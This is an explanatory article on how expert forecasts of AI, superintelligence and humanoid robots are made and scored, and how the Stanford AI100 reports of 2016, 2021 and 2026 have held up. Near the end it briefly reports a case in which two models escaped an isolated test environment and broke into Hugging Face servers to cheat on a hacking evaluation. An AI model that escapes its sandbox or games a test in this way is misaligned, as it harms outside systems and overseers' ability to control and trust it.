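# Expert forecasts of AI, superintelligence and humanoid robots, and how they have held up

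## What expert forecasts of AI measure

Expert forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are specialists' predictions of what machines will be able to do, and when. Researchers have collected them since at least 1972, when the computer scientist Donald Michie polled people at a lecture series at University College London. Most of them thought that something like human-level machine intelligence was at least 50 years away. In *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee counted eleven further surveys from 2006 onwards, and others have followed.

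The dates given in some of these forecasts have now passed. Checking the forecasts is difficult because the result depends on whom the researchers asked and, more than most readers would guess, on exactly what they asked about.

### Panels, surveys and tournaments

An expert panel is a small group that writes one agreed report, usually without numerical probabilities. Members can explain why they expect something and which obstacles they see. But readers cannot tell whether the agreed view was unanimous or a compromise, and they cannot score a forecast worded only as "unlikely". If one reader takes the word to mean 5% and another 35%, they will disagree years later about whether the panel was wrong.

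In an expert survey, many specialists answer the same questionnaire separately and the researchers combine the answers. The results show the range of opinion, but only among the people who replied. In 2018 Gruetzemacher and colleagues put the same questions to people at two mainstream AI conferences and at a conference devoted to human-level AI. Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates, with more confidence. Respondents' expertise also may not extend to forecasting. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports a very large survey, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that their respondents are "experts in AI research, not AI forecasting".

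A forecasting tournament asks people for probabilities and later scores them against what happened. Tournaments have identified superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record who need not know anything special about AI. Most of them earned the label by finishing a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a geopolitical tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Scoring requires every question to have a checkable answer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, points out that forecasting websites have to replace a broad idea of human-level AI with narrower criteria. Narrower criteria are easier to meet, and this alone probably makes the websites' dates earlier than those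 from surveys.

The newest form of expert forecast comes from a panel that answers questions repeatedly. Murphy and colleagues send monthly questionnaires to a panel of 339 experts. They designed it to address the faults they saw in one-off surveys: skewed samples, opinions that change after the survey closes, vague questions, forecasts too distant to check in time, and respondents with little reason to try hard. Returning to the same people helps researchers tell whether opinions have changed or different people have replied, but it doesn't correct for anything the whole panel overlooks.

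### Minds and bodies

Surveys of AI researchers most often use high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as their target. The research group AI Impacts defines it in its surveys as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when engineers could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both exclude work for which being human is a qualification, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues instructed respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both, so FAOL could arrive while most people still had jobs. This is easy to miss, and even Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

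"Every task" includes plumbing and nursing, so a forecast of HLMI is partly a forecast about robots, whether or not the respondent thought of them. Surveys also define HLMI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) reports a 2019 survey in which HLMI stood for human-level machine intelligence and meant that machines could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet that definition and still fail at many manual jobs.

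Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an even looser term. Roughly, it means AI that matches skilled humans across most kinds of work. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) quotes this definition while arguing that counting or ignoring physical tasks is a value judgement about which work matters. The choice can also shift a forecast by years. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) deliberately leaves out motor skills and touch in order to measure only mental abilities. The AGI question in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a later round of the repeated panel, covers only non-physical work. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, has a long-running AGI question that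 includes a robotics condition. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of the field by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that this condition is too strict because robotics lags, and that the rest of the definition is too lax because it doesn't test for long projects or new scientific ideas.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), sets a higher bar, a system that would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years.

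| Term | Who uses it so | The bar | Does physical work count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Grace and colleagues | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes, by implication |
| HLMI | Zhang and colleagues | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median paid person | Yes, but machines may fail at some of it |
| AGI | Forecasting Research Institute | Better than a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | No |
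| AGI | Hendrycks and colleagues | The cognitive abilities of a well-educated person | No |
| AGI | Metaculus, as 80,000 Hours describes it | Four conditions, one of them on robotics | Yes |
| AGI | Genewein and colleagues | The median human on most cognitive tasks | No |

The standards body ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism that moves around, handles things or positions them with some autonomy, meaning that it does the task from its own sensing without human intervention. A humanoid robot has a roughly human shape, usually with two arms and two legs, but the shape doesn't guarantee any skill. If a person is steering the humanoid in a company's film of it folding shirts, it is only a "robotic device" by ISO's definition. *Humanoid Robots* (2025), from the International Federation of Robotics, explains that the case for the human shape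 is that people have built homes and workplaces around their own bodies. According to Foundry Trade Journal's *Humanoid Robots*, an account of the federation's position paper, some humanoids at the time moved nimbly and others coped with intellectual problems, but none did both.

Superintelligence and highly capable humanoid robots could therefore arrive at different times. A superintelligence could run in a data centre and act on the world through text, code and the people who follow its advice. A humanoid that cleans kitchens and wires houses would need the skills of a good cleaner and a good electrician, but not superintelligence. When a Stanford panel denied in 2016 that a race of superhuman robots was on the horizon, it combined the two forecasts in one phrase. The chance of both happening can't exceed the chance of the less likely one. If someone gives superintelligence by some date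 a 40% chance and highly capable humanoids 30%, the chance of both is at most 30%, and 12% if the two are independent. They probably are not, since a superintelligence might design the robots. Someone who gives both together a 5% chance might think superintelligence almost certain and good robots very unlikely, or the reverse.

As of December 2026, AI has advanced much further in intellectual work than in physical work. AI systems have proved that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. They have also produced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Other systems have translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and found and drafted patches for nearly a thousand security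 holes in the core of the Linux operating system. Genewein and colleagues, who list these results, rate current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough for AGI. For physical work, the survey *Physical AI* (October 2026) describes the ultimate goal as "physical AGI", a machine that could handle unfamiliar real-world problems about as well as a capable person. It leaves open whether present methods can support more than a growing stock of predefined tasks.

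### Probabilities and dates

A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 20% chance that a robot will be able to do a particular task by the end of 2030. Researchers often summarise a group's forecasts with the median, or middle answer, because a few extreme answers can greatly change the average. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when a single, broadly capable system would have a 50% chance of being able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid for. The median answer was 50 years and the average was 106 years.

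A survey can ask about timing by fixing the probability ("By what year is it 50% likely?") or by fixing the year ("How likely is it by 2040?"). A perfectly consistent person who answers "2040" to the first question would answer "50%" to the second. Real respondents are not this consistent. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the date by which HLMI was 50% likely was 17 years away when Grace and colleagues fixed the probabilities and 34 years away when they fixed the years. Nobody knows which version is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight.

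Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three points, then averaged the curves. The published "50% by" year is when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which may differ from every date the respondents gave and from the median of their dates.

A forecast date can also depend on a condition, which people often leave out when they repeat the date. In spring 2026 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050. Summarizing the forecast as "experts expect AGI in 2050" omits that condition. Half of 80% is 40%, so the two medians together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050, and a 50% chance only some years later.

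### Resolution and scoring

Resolution is the decision, under rules fixed beforehand, on whether a forecast event has happened. It is trivial for a chess match, but for AI it can be the hardest part of the work. In many survey questions, respondents estimate when AI will first achieve a milestone, which is a single described task. The AI Impacts surveys count a milestone as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it within a year if it chose to. A milestone can therefore be feasible before anyone has achieved it, and fair-minded judges may disagree about whether it is. The AGI question just described avoids this problem by using a panel vote, which gives a clear answer but only establishes the panel's opinion.

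Once an event has resolved, the usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25. Some publishers reverse the scale. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, displays one set of results on an index where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

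Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 20%. If she reports 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. If she rounds down to 0% to sound decisive, it is 0.20, and if she hedges at 50%, it is 0.25. In general, a person who believes q and reports r has an expected score of (r − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when r equals q. Statisticians call scoring rules with this property proper. Murphy and colleagues tie their panel's pay to rules of this kind.

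A bad score on one question does not show that the probability was wrong, since events with a 20% chance happen one time in five. A single outcome can disprove only a forecast of 0% or 100%, but it does provide some evidence about other forecasts. If one forecaster gave an event a 20% chance, another gave it 70%, and it happened, a reader who had trusted the two equally should now favour the second by 70 to 20, or 3.5 to 1. A firmer judgement requires many questions. Of a hundred events that a forecaster puts at 20%, for example, about twenty should occur. AI milestones are poorly suited to this test because one surprise, such as the sudden success of language models, can bring a dozen of them forward together. If a forecaster misses all twelve for the same reason, the evidence is closer to that from one miss than from twelve separate ones.

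Forecasts for 2050 can't be scored yet, but researchers can ask short-term questions alongside the long-term ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did this in 2018, asking, among other things, how likely it was that highly automated cars would be available by the end of 2019 and fully self-driving ones by the end of 2021. Murphy and colleagues plan to test whether people who do well on short-term questions differ from others in their long-term forecasts. Sarma and colleagues doubt how much such a test can show, because skill on short-term, well-specified questions may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

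In the spring 2026 round, the panel's experts also forecast a benchmark from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. It measures how long a software task a model can complete with 80% success, in hours of a human expert's time. The record was 1.5 hours when the round opened on April 20, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, before the round closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Most of the progress that the median expert expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks. The experts' AGI date of 2050 is probably too late as well if they extrapolated it from the pace of software skills, but a coding benchmark is weak evidence about it if they were thinking of everything else that professionals do at work.

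## The Stanford panel of 2016 and its claim about superhuman robots

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) is a Stanford University programme that appoints a new expert panel every five years to assess AI and its effects on people. Its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), denied that a race of superhuman robots was "on the horizon or probably even possible". Most of the report is about more ordinary matters, such as cars, vacuum cleaners, hospital scans and homework. Its panel of 17 people described what AI would probably do in a typical North American city by 2030, and about three-quarters of that period has now passed.

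### From Asilomar to Stanford

AI100 grew out of a panel that Eric Horvitz assembled in 2008 to consider the future of AI. Horvitz was a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, most of them AI researchers. They divided into subgroups on short-term problems, long-term prospects, and law and ethics. After several months of email and phone calls, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the safety of recombinant DNA in 1975.

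The long-term subgroup discussed an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about this idea and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. Some panelists still wanted research to define an intelligence explosion better and work out how likely it was. The subgroup also suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. The two chairs did not give these reasons themselves, but they remarked that AI scientists found their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

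*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), a set of slides from December of that year, lists "differences" over the rise of superintelligence among the AAAI panel's findings. This doesn't contradict the 2009 summary, since a group can be sceptical overall and still have differences. But the summary probably gave readers the impression of fewer dissenters than the slides did, and without a vote nobody outside the room can say how many there were.

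Horvitz thought the exercise worth repeating. In early 2014 he proposed a hundred-year programme, AI100, to Stanford, which accepted it that June. His founding memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), proposed 18 topics, including loss of control. He treated it as an open question whether superintelligences that act against human wishes were possible, and asked how they might arise and what research would help people understand the danger. He wrote that studies might calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible, or might show how to make those outcomes less likely.

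A seven-member standing committee chaired by the computer scientist Barbara Grosz wrote the first panel's instructions in 2015. The committee considered a survey of AI's subfields and a study of a single technology, but chose to focus on everyday life in a typical North American city in 2030, leaving out military uses. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, chaired the panel, which included AI researchers from universities and companies as well as scholars of law, economics and policy. The panel chose eight domains: transportation, home and service robots, healthcare, education, low-resource communities, public safety, employment, and entertainment.

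Five of the 2016 panel's 17 members had sat on the AAAI panel, as had four of the seven committee members. The 2016 panel's scepticism about superhuman machines is therefore weaker evidence than the same view from an unconnected group would be.

The panel worked for about a year and published an agreed text that records no votes or dissents. Its forecasts use words such as "likely", "soon" and "the foreseeable future" instead of probabilities. The standing committee nevertheless hoped that later readers would learn from what the report predicted correctly and what it got wrong. AI100 later recounted that the committee had asked the next panel, which reported in 2021, to reflect on what had changed.

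### "On the horizon" and "probably even possible"

In the report's overview, the panel contrasts real AI with films and claims that superhuman robots are not coming soon and probably never could exist. The second claim is much stronger than the first. To defend the first, the panel needed to show only that existing robots were far from superhuman and that the obstacles were being overcome slowly, while the second required an obstacle that no later engineering could remove.

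The report contains a reasonable case for the timing claim. The panel wrote that robots could already find their way around places where nothing moved, but handling objects was still a research problem. Deep learning, the method behind recent advances in recognising speech and images, was only beginning to affect robotics, largely because labelled examples were far harder to collect for robots. A robot can learn by trial and error instead, but its errors may damage it or hurt someone.

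The record for home robots was also poor. Electrolux began selling the first commercial home robot, a vacuum cleaner, in 2001. A year later iRobot released the Roomba at a tenth of the price. It had 512 bytes of working memory and just enough intelligence to avoid falling down stairs. By 2016 there were sixteen million Roombas and their software had improved greatly, but the many other home robots people had expected had not appeared.

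Ten years later, the timing claim still holds. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review rates some humanoids as ready for use today in low-risk areas, which is far short of superhuman. The panel didn't say what date it had in mind. If it meant 2030, the claim could still be proved wrong in the next four years.

The panel gave no argument for its claim about possibility, and its own account of intelligence suggests the opposite. It placed calculators, thermostats, animal brains and human brains on one spectrum, and wrote that the difference between a calculator and a human brain is "not one of kind, but of scale, speed ...". It added that this view gives the human brain no special status, and that many systems, such as those that schedule thousands of flights a day, already exceed human intelligence at least in speed. Someone who accepts all this can still believe that superhuman machines are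 impossible, but has to explain what limits their scale or generality.

The report describes two obstacles elsewhere, but neither is such a limit. The panel expected practitioners to discover the "inevitable limitations" of deep learning systems that learn a whole task from data, but these are limits of one method, and the panel expected older methods to return and make up for them. It also pointed to the high cost of reliable mechanical devices, but only as a constraint "for the foreseeable future", so this is another argument about timing. Human bodies are evidence against a permanent barrier, since they show that matter can be arranged to do skilled manual work. Engineers already build machines that are stronger, faster or more precise than people. Combining these qualities with human versatility may take a very long time, but the panel gave no reason why it would be impossible.

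A more charitable reading takes "race" to mean what superhuman robots often are in films, a species that has its own purposes and builds its own successors. If the panel meant to deny only this, its claim is easier to defend but much less informative, because it leaves open whether companies could build and sell robots that outperform people at every physical job.

The claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible has no date on which it can be scored. We would expect each year to pass without them whether they are impossible or merely difficult to build, and only their arrival would settle whether they are possible. The word "probably" also makes the claim harder to score because it has no number attached.

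The panel had a reason to reassure people. It warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting missteps could slow AI's development or drive it underground, and hold back work on making it safe. That may be true, but it isn't evidence about what engineers can build.

### General-purpose AI and machines with goals

The panel also wrote that none of the approaches it had considered suggested that a "general purpose" AI existed at the time. This was correct in 2016. IBM's Watson had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten a champion at the board game Go, but neither could play the other's game. The panel observed that each application required years of specialised research and its own careful construction.

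This observation soon proved a poor guide to 2030. Researchers began to train single language models on enormous amounts of text, and people now use the same model to translate a letter, write a program and explain a blood test. Whether or not such models count as AGI, developers no longer need years of separate research for each new use. Most of the panel's forecasts for the eight domains seem to assume that AI would stay specialised until 2030, though the panel never predicted this.

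The Stanford panel also expected AI to advance gradually, without sudden jumps in technique, but allowed that small improvements in methods, computing power or data could occasionally produce "novel, game-changing applications". Language models fit this exception. Most of them use the transformer, a network design that appeared in 2017, and much of the later progress came from giving such networks far more data and computing power. Horvitz listed a warning to be ready for a jump in machine learning among the AAAI panel's short-term findings. If the participants gave that warning in 2009, they were closer to the truth than the Stanford panel. But the summary published that year doesn't contain it, and by 2016 Horvitz had seen deep learning take off.

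The panel wrote that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" and predicted that nobody was likely to in the near future. Its only argument was its general point that AI systems were specialised, and it didn't define the terms. On a loose definition, even a harmless thermostat sustains a goal for years. The AI systems that translated the 500,000-line program pursued a distant result through many steps, but people chose that result, and the systems had no evident reason to keep pursuing it once the job was done. The forecast has probably held if "self-sustaining" means that a machine keeps a goal of its own whatever its users want, but it failed within ten years if the term means working towards a distant result without instructions for each step.

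The panel put this statement directly after its finding that AI was not an imminent threat to humankind, apparently as support. The support is weak, because a machine can do great harm while pursuing a goal that somebody gave it. The panel recognized this risk, writing that people would be able to use AI for harmful purposes. Its instructions had excluded military uses, where the harm might be greatest.

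### Replies from Tegmark and Russell

Other researchers objected almost immediately to the panel's claim that superhuman robots were probably impossible. MIT Technology Review's *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe*, published on 1 September 2016, quotes Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which studies technologies that might threaten humanity. Tegmark agreed with the panel about AI's opportunities, but he called the claim "controversial" and said some AI researchers thought it "too pessimistic", meaning that the panel had underrated the technology.

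Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who was launching a centre for AI safety research that week, accepted that AI was no imminent threat. But he rejected the conclusion that there was "no long-term risk", which he thought the panel implied by dismissing those who had raised long-term concerns. In November, Russell and Allan Dafoe answered such dismissals in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

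Tegmark's comment shows that experts disagreed, but not who was right. Russell's objection is more serious, because the absence of a threat in 2016 is little evidence about 2050 or 2100. The report's only basis for extending its reassurance that far is its suggestion that superhuman robots are probably impossible, for which the panel gave no argument.

Oren Etzioni, a panel member who also polled AI researchers about superintelligence in 2016, told MIT Technology Review that "the fearmongering is not based on any data". He was right that no data showed superhuman machines were coming, but none showed they were impossible either. Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech professor who studies autonomous weapons, welcomed the report as more sober than the usual warnings of doom, which is a fair description of its chapters on particular uses of AI.

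### The forecasts for 2030

Those chapters contain forecasts specific enough to check. The table marks forecasts that have not come true as "not yet" because the deadline is still four years away.

| Forecast for 2030 | State in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving vehicles are commonplace | Waymo gives over half a million driverless rides a week, but most people still drive themselves | Partly |
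| Cars drive better than people | Far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, but trouble with some unusual situations | Partly |
| Traffic jams and parking problems are obsolete | Both are still common | Not yet |
| Special-purpose robots deliver packages and clean offices | Purpose-built robots are common in factories and warehouses, but people still do most deliveries and office cleaning | Partly |
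| Home robots do only narrowly defined jobs | Robots in wide use are still built for specific jobs | Met so far |
| AI helps with diagnosis, but radiology is not fully automated | AI beats physicians on difficult simulated cases, and radiologists still have work | Met so far, though too cautious about AI's ability |
| AI tutoring spreads without replacing teachers | Students use it widely, and trials disagree about its benefits | Met so far |

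#### Self-driving cars

The panel's boldest forecasts were about cars. It wrote that self-driving transport would "soon be commonplace" and could enter daily life so suddenly that it surprised the public. It expected city-dwellers to own fewer cars and live further from work. The panel also repeated another publication's prediction that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020, which was wrong.

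The panel had some reason for confidence. In 2004 no team finished a desert course for driverless vehicles in a contest held by DARPA, a US defence research agency. By 2016 Google's self-driving cars had logged 1.5 million miles, and the panel noted that few people had predicted such progress. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had covered more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026 and now provides more than half a million rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). At about 26 million rides a year, or one for every thirteen people in the United States, Waymo is a real transport service but still far from replacing the private car.

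The panel was largely right about safety. In Waymo's analysis of those miles, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. But this is an average, and a car can do well on average while handling some rare situations badly. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions and nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars were still running on city streets a week later. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, November 2026).

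The panel itself explained that experts once thought city driving too hard to automate because of pedestrians, heavy traffic and the many unexpected events outside the car's control. It seems to have concluded from the rapid progress since 2004 that the remaining work would go quickly too, but that work consisted largely of handling unexpected events. Engineers can demonstrate a car once it copes with ordinary traffic, but before a company can remove the driver, the car must cope with nearly everything, including closed freeways.

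Another weakness is that the panel wrote about the cars' skill, their spread and their effects on cities with much the same confidence, although each step after the first depends on the one before it. For the cars to spread, regulators also have to allow them and customers have to be able to afford them. For cities to change, people then have to give up their own cars and move house. If the first step has an 80% chance, and each later step has an 80% chance once the one before it has happened, the chance of all three is only 51%. So far the results have followed this order, with skill well ahead of use and hardly any visible change in where people live. Traffic jams could even get worse, since the panel conceded that empty vehicles and longer trips might increase the total distance driven.

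#### Robots, diagnosis and tutoring

The panel was much more cautious about robots in buildings, and those forecasts have held up better. AI100 forecast that special-purpose machines would deliver packages, clean offices and enhance security, but that technical constraints and costs would limit them to narrow uses. It thought research on robot arms might become useful in the home "perhaps around 2025". Household robots are still mostly single-purpose. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who sat on the panel, still argues that the human shape misleads people. In Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, he says people expect a humanoid to do "everything a human can". The article contrasts this expectation with the robots in wide use, such as factory arms that repeat one movement and machines that move pallets in Amazon's warehouses. Brooks helped write the forecast, so he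 is not a neutral judge of it, but the warehouse robots are good evidence for it.

Warehouse robots are weaker evidence for the forecast about deliveries. The panel imagined self-driving trucks and robots that could climb the stairs to the front door. A robot moving a pallet across a flat floor doesn't have to deal with stairs, or with the gates, dogs and wet pavements that make the last few metres of a delivery difficult.

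In medicine, AI can now do more than the panel predicted. The panel expected software to sort medical images by urgency and give second opinions, but thought fully automated radiology would probably not arrive by 2030. For other diagnoses, it imagined a physician supervising the software and using experience and intuition to judge its conclusions. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) compared the company's system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both asked questions and ordered tests. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians 47%.

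These results undermine the panel's division of labour, because a supervisor who is right less than half the time may overrule the software when it is correct. They don't show that hospitals can do without physicians, who also examine patients, explain the options and take responsibility for the decision. The panel expected the main obstacles to be regulation, poor access to data and a lack of trust among doctors and patients. That still seems to explain well why medical AI has spread more slowly than it has improved.

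The main point of the education forecast has come true, as tutoring software has spread without replacing teachers. The panel attributed the slow uptake before 2016 partly to a lack of solid evidence that such software helped students learn, and the evidence is still mixed. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with the company's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found that the Khan Academy learning site produced small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools, about the same with an AI tutor as without one, but students seldom used the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same courses at a US university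 and found that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations. The panel had forecast wider use on the condition that the software was combined well with face-to-face teaching. The teacher-led trial in Sierra Leone fits that condition, but the three trials differ in too many other ways to show that the teachers' involvement explains its better result.

#### Reasoning and creative work

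The panel was most clearly too cautious about intellectual work. It wrote that people would probably concentrate on what machines could not do as well, "including complex reasoning and creative expression". Within ten years AI systems were proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians. The panel had also noted that researchers were paying less attention to automated theorem proving and other methods based on logic, and it predicted that some of these older approaches would return. That prediction was partly right, since the Lean proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is checked using formal logic. But the proof was found using deep learning, whose limits the panel had called inevitable.

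## Later panels: Stanford 2021, AAAI 2025 and the International AI Safety Report

The second AI100 panel published its report in September 2021, fourteen months before ChatGPT launched. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the panel. Only one of its 17 members, the roboticist Julie Shah, had served on the 2016 panel, so any agreement between the two reports is mostly agreement between different people.

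The panel also used a new format, answering 12 standing questions rather than describing eight areas of life in a North American city. AIhub's *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* (2021) lists the questions, which cover topics such as the prospects for more general AI and the most pressing dangers. AI100 now puts the same questions to a new panel every five years. This makes the reports easier to compare, but when an answer changes, readers can't tell how much of the change comes from new evidence and how much from new members.

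### General AI in the 2021 report

In *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms*, the 2021 panel judged that the leading AI applications were all still narrow and that fully general AI was far off. It discussed three lines of research that might bring general AI closer.

The first was self-supervised learning with the transformer. A model trained this way learns to predict missing parts of its data, such as the next word of a sentence, so nobody has to label examples for it. The 2016 panel had blamed a shortage of labelled examples for deep learning's slow start in robotics. Self-supervised learning removed that obstacle for text, because people had already put a huge amount of writing online. There was no comparable record of how hands grip and move things, which is probably one reason language models have improved faster than robots.

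The second line was making deep reinforcement learning more general. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a reward when they work. The third was common sense, such as knowing not to put a full cup in a coat pocket.

Developers now build their best language models largely from the first two, training a transformer to predict text and then improving it with reinforcement learning. The panel therefore identified the right methods five years ahead but greatly underestimated what they would achieve. Its clearest mistake was about common sense. According to SVVN's *Báo cáo của Đại học Stanford*, a Vietnamese newspaper article about AI100's third report, the 2021 panel thought AI was unlikely to develop common-sense reasoning, and large language models then proved it wrong. That verdict is fair for questions put in words, but a robot in an unfamiliar kitchen also needs common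 sense about objects, and a chatbot's answers are weak evidence that the robot would have it.

The panel's list of "grand challenge" problems is easier to check than its view that general AI was far off. One was the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In November 2026, AIhub reported, Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Another challenge on the list was RoboCup, a robot football competition whose organisers want a team of humanoids to beat the human World Cup winners by 2050. Robots still can't compete with a professional team. Both challenges looked distant in 2021, and the panel called them equally "open", with no hint that AI would meet one within four years.

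The 2021 panel also commented on the first report without rewriting it, so the sentence about superhuman robots is still there. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* presents the original text with the panel's notes, which readers can switch off.

The bigger revision was to the first report's optimism. The 2016 panel had written that AI was changing daily life "almost entirely in ways that improve human health, safety, and productivity". The 2021 panel thought it was now urgent to consider the harm AI was doing as it spread. It discussed the dangers of too much faith in technical fixes, using statistics to decide questions of justice, disinformation, and discrimination in medicine. None of the headings in that discussion was about people losing control of AI.

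### The third Stanford report

AI100 published its third report, *AI Goes Mainstream*, on 10 November 2026. According to Constantin's *Stanford AI100 report* (2026), Michael Wooldridge, a computer scientist at Oxford, chaired the panel of 12. One member, Toby Walsh, had also worked on the 2021 report.

One of the new panel's 12 main findings, as reproduced in Smith's *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (2026), is that few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today. The panel names the creative industries, mathematics and software development as fields that people had believed to be beyond AI's reach. Wooldridge gave a talk at Stanford a week later, which Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026) announced as a discussion of why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling the transformer would go.

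Insiders had a reasonable excuse for underestimating scaling, the practice of building AI with ever more data and computing power. In 2021 they could see that larger models predicted text better, but it was much less clear which skills would come with better prediction. A forecaster could have known the trend perfectly and still not guessed that models would learn to write working programs.

The panel also found that AI risks once dismissed as science fiction are now emerging, whereas the first report opened by calling the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels fictional. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes a case that OpenAI confirmed in July. Two of its models, one of them unreleased, escaped the isolated environment where the company was testing their hacking skills and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where people share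 AI models. They did this to cheat on the test, without being told to. The models had no bodies and, as far as anyone knows, no lasting goals of their own, and the trouble came from an ordinary goal that people had set.

The 2026 panel expects less from scaling over the next few years. Constantin reports that developers are running short of new, high-quality data and that the computing power for the most advanced models costs too much. The panel expects cleverer algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason before they answer. If the best models in 2031 are much larger than today's, the panel will have been wrong about size, even if it was right that reasoning time mattered more.

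The panel's broadest forecast is that, if the present pace continues, the next five years should surprise us just as much as the last five. This is much harder to check, because almost anything could count as a surprise. It is still useful as advice to give wider ranges, but it isn't a reason to move every date earlier. The 2016 panel expected self-driving cars too soon and complex reasoning too late, so moving all its dates earlier would have made its forecasts about cars worse.

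### The AAAI question about scaling

AAAI, the association behind the 2008 panel on AI's long-term future, published a report by another panel in March 2025. AAAI's outgoing president, Francesca Rossi, led the panel, and its report covers 17 topics, according to AIhub's *AAAI presidential panel* (2026). The report has separate chapters on AGI and embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body, two subjects that the Stanford panel had combined in 2016.

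Rossi's panel had experts write the chapters, and it also sent a questionnaire to the wider research community and received about 475 replies. About two-thirds came from people in universities and about a fifth from people in corporate research. The chapters report the survey answers alongside the experts' text, so readers can see whether the wider community agrees with the experts.

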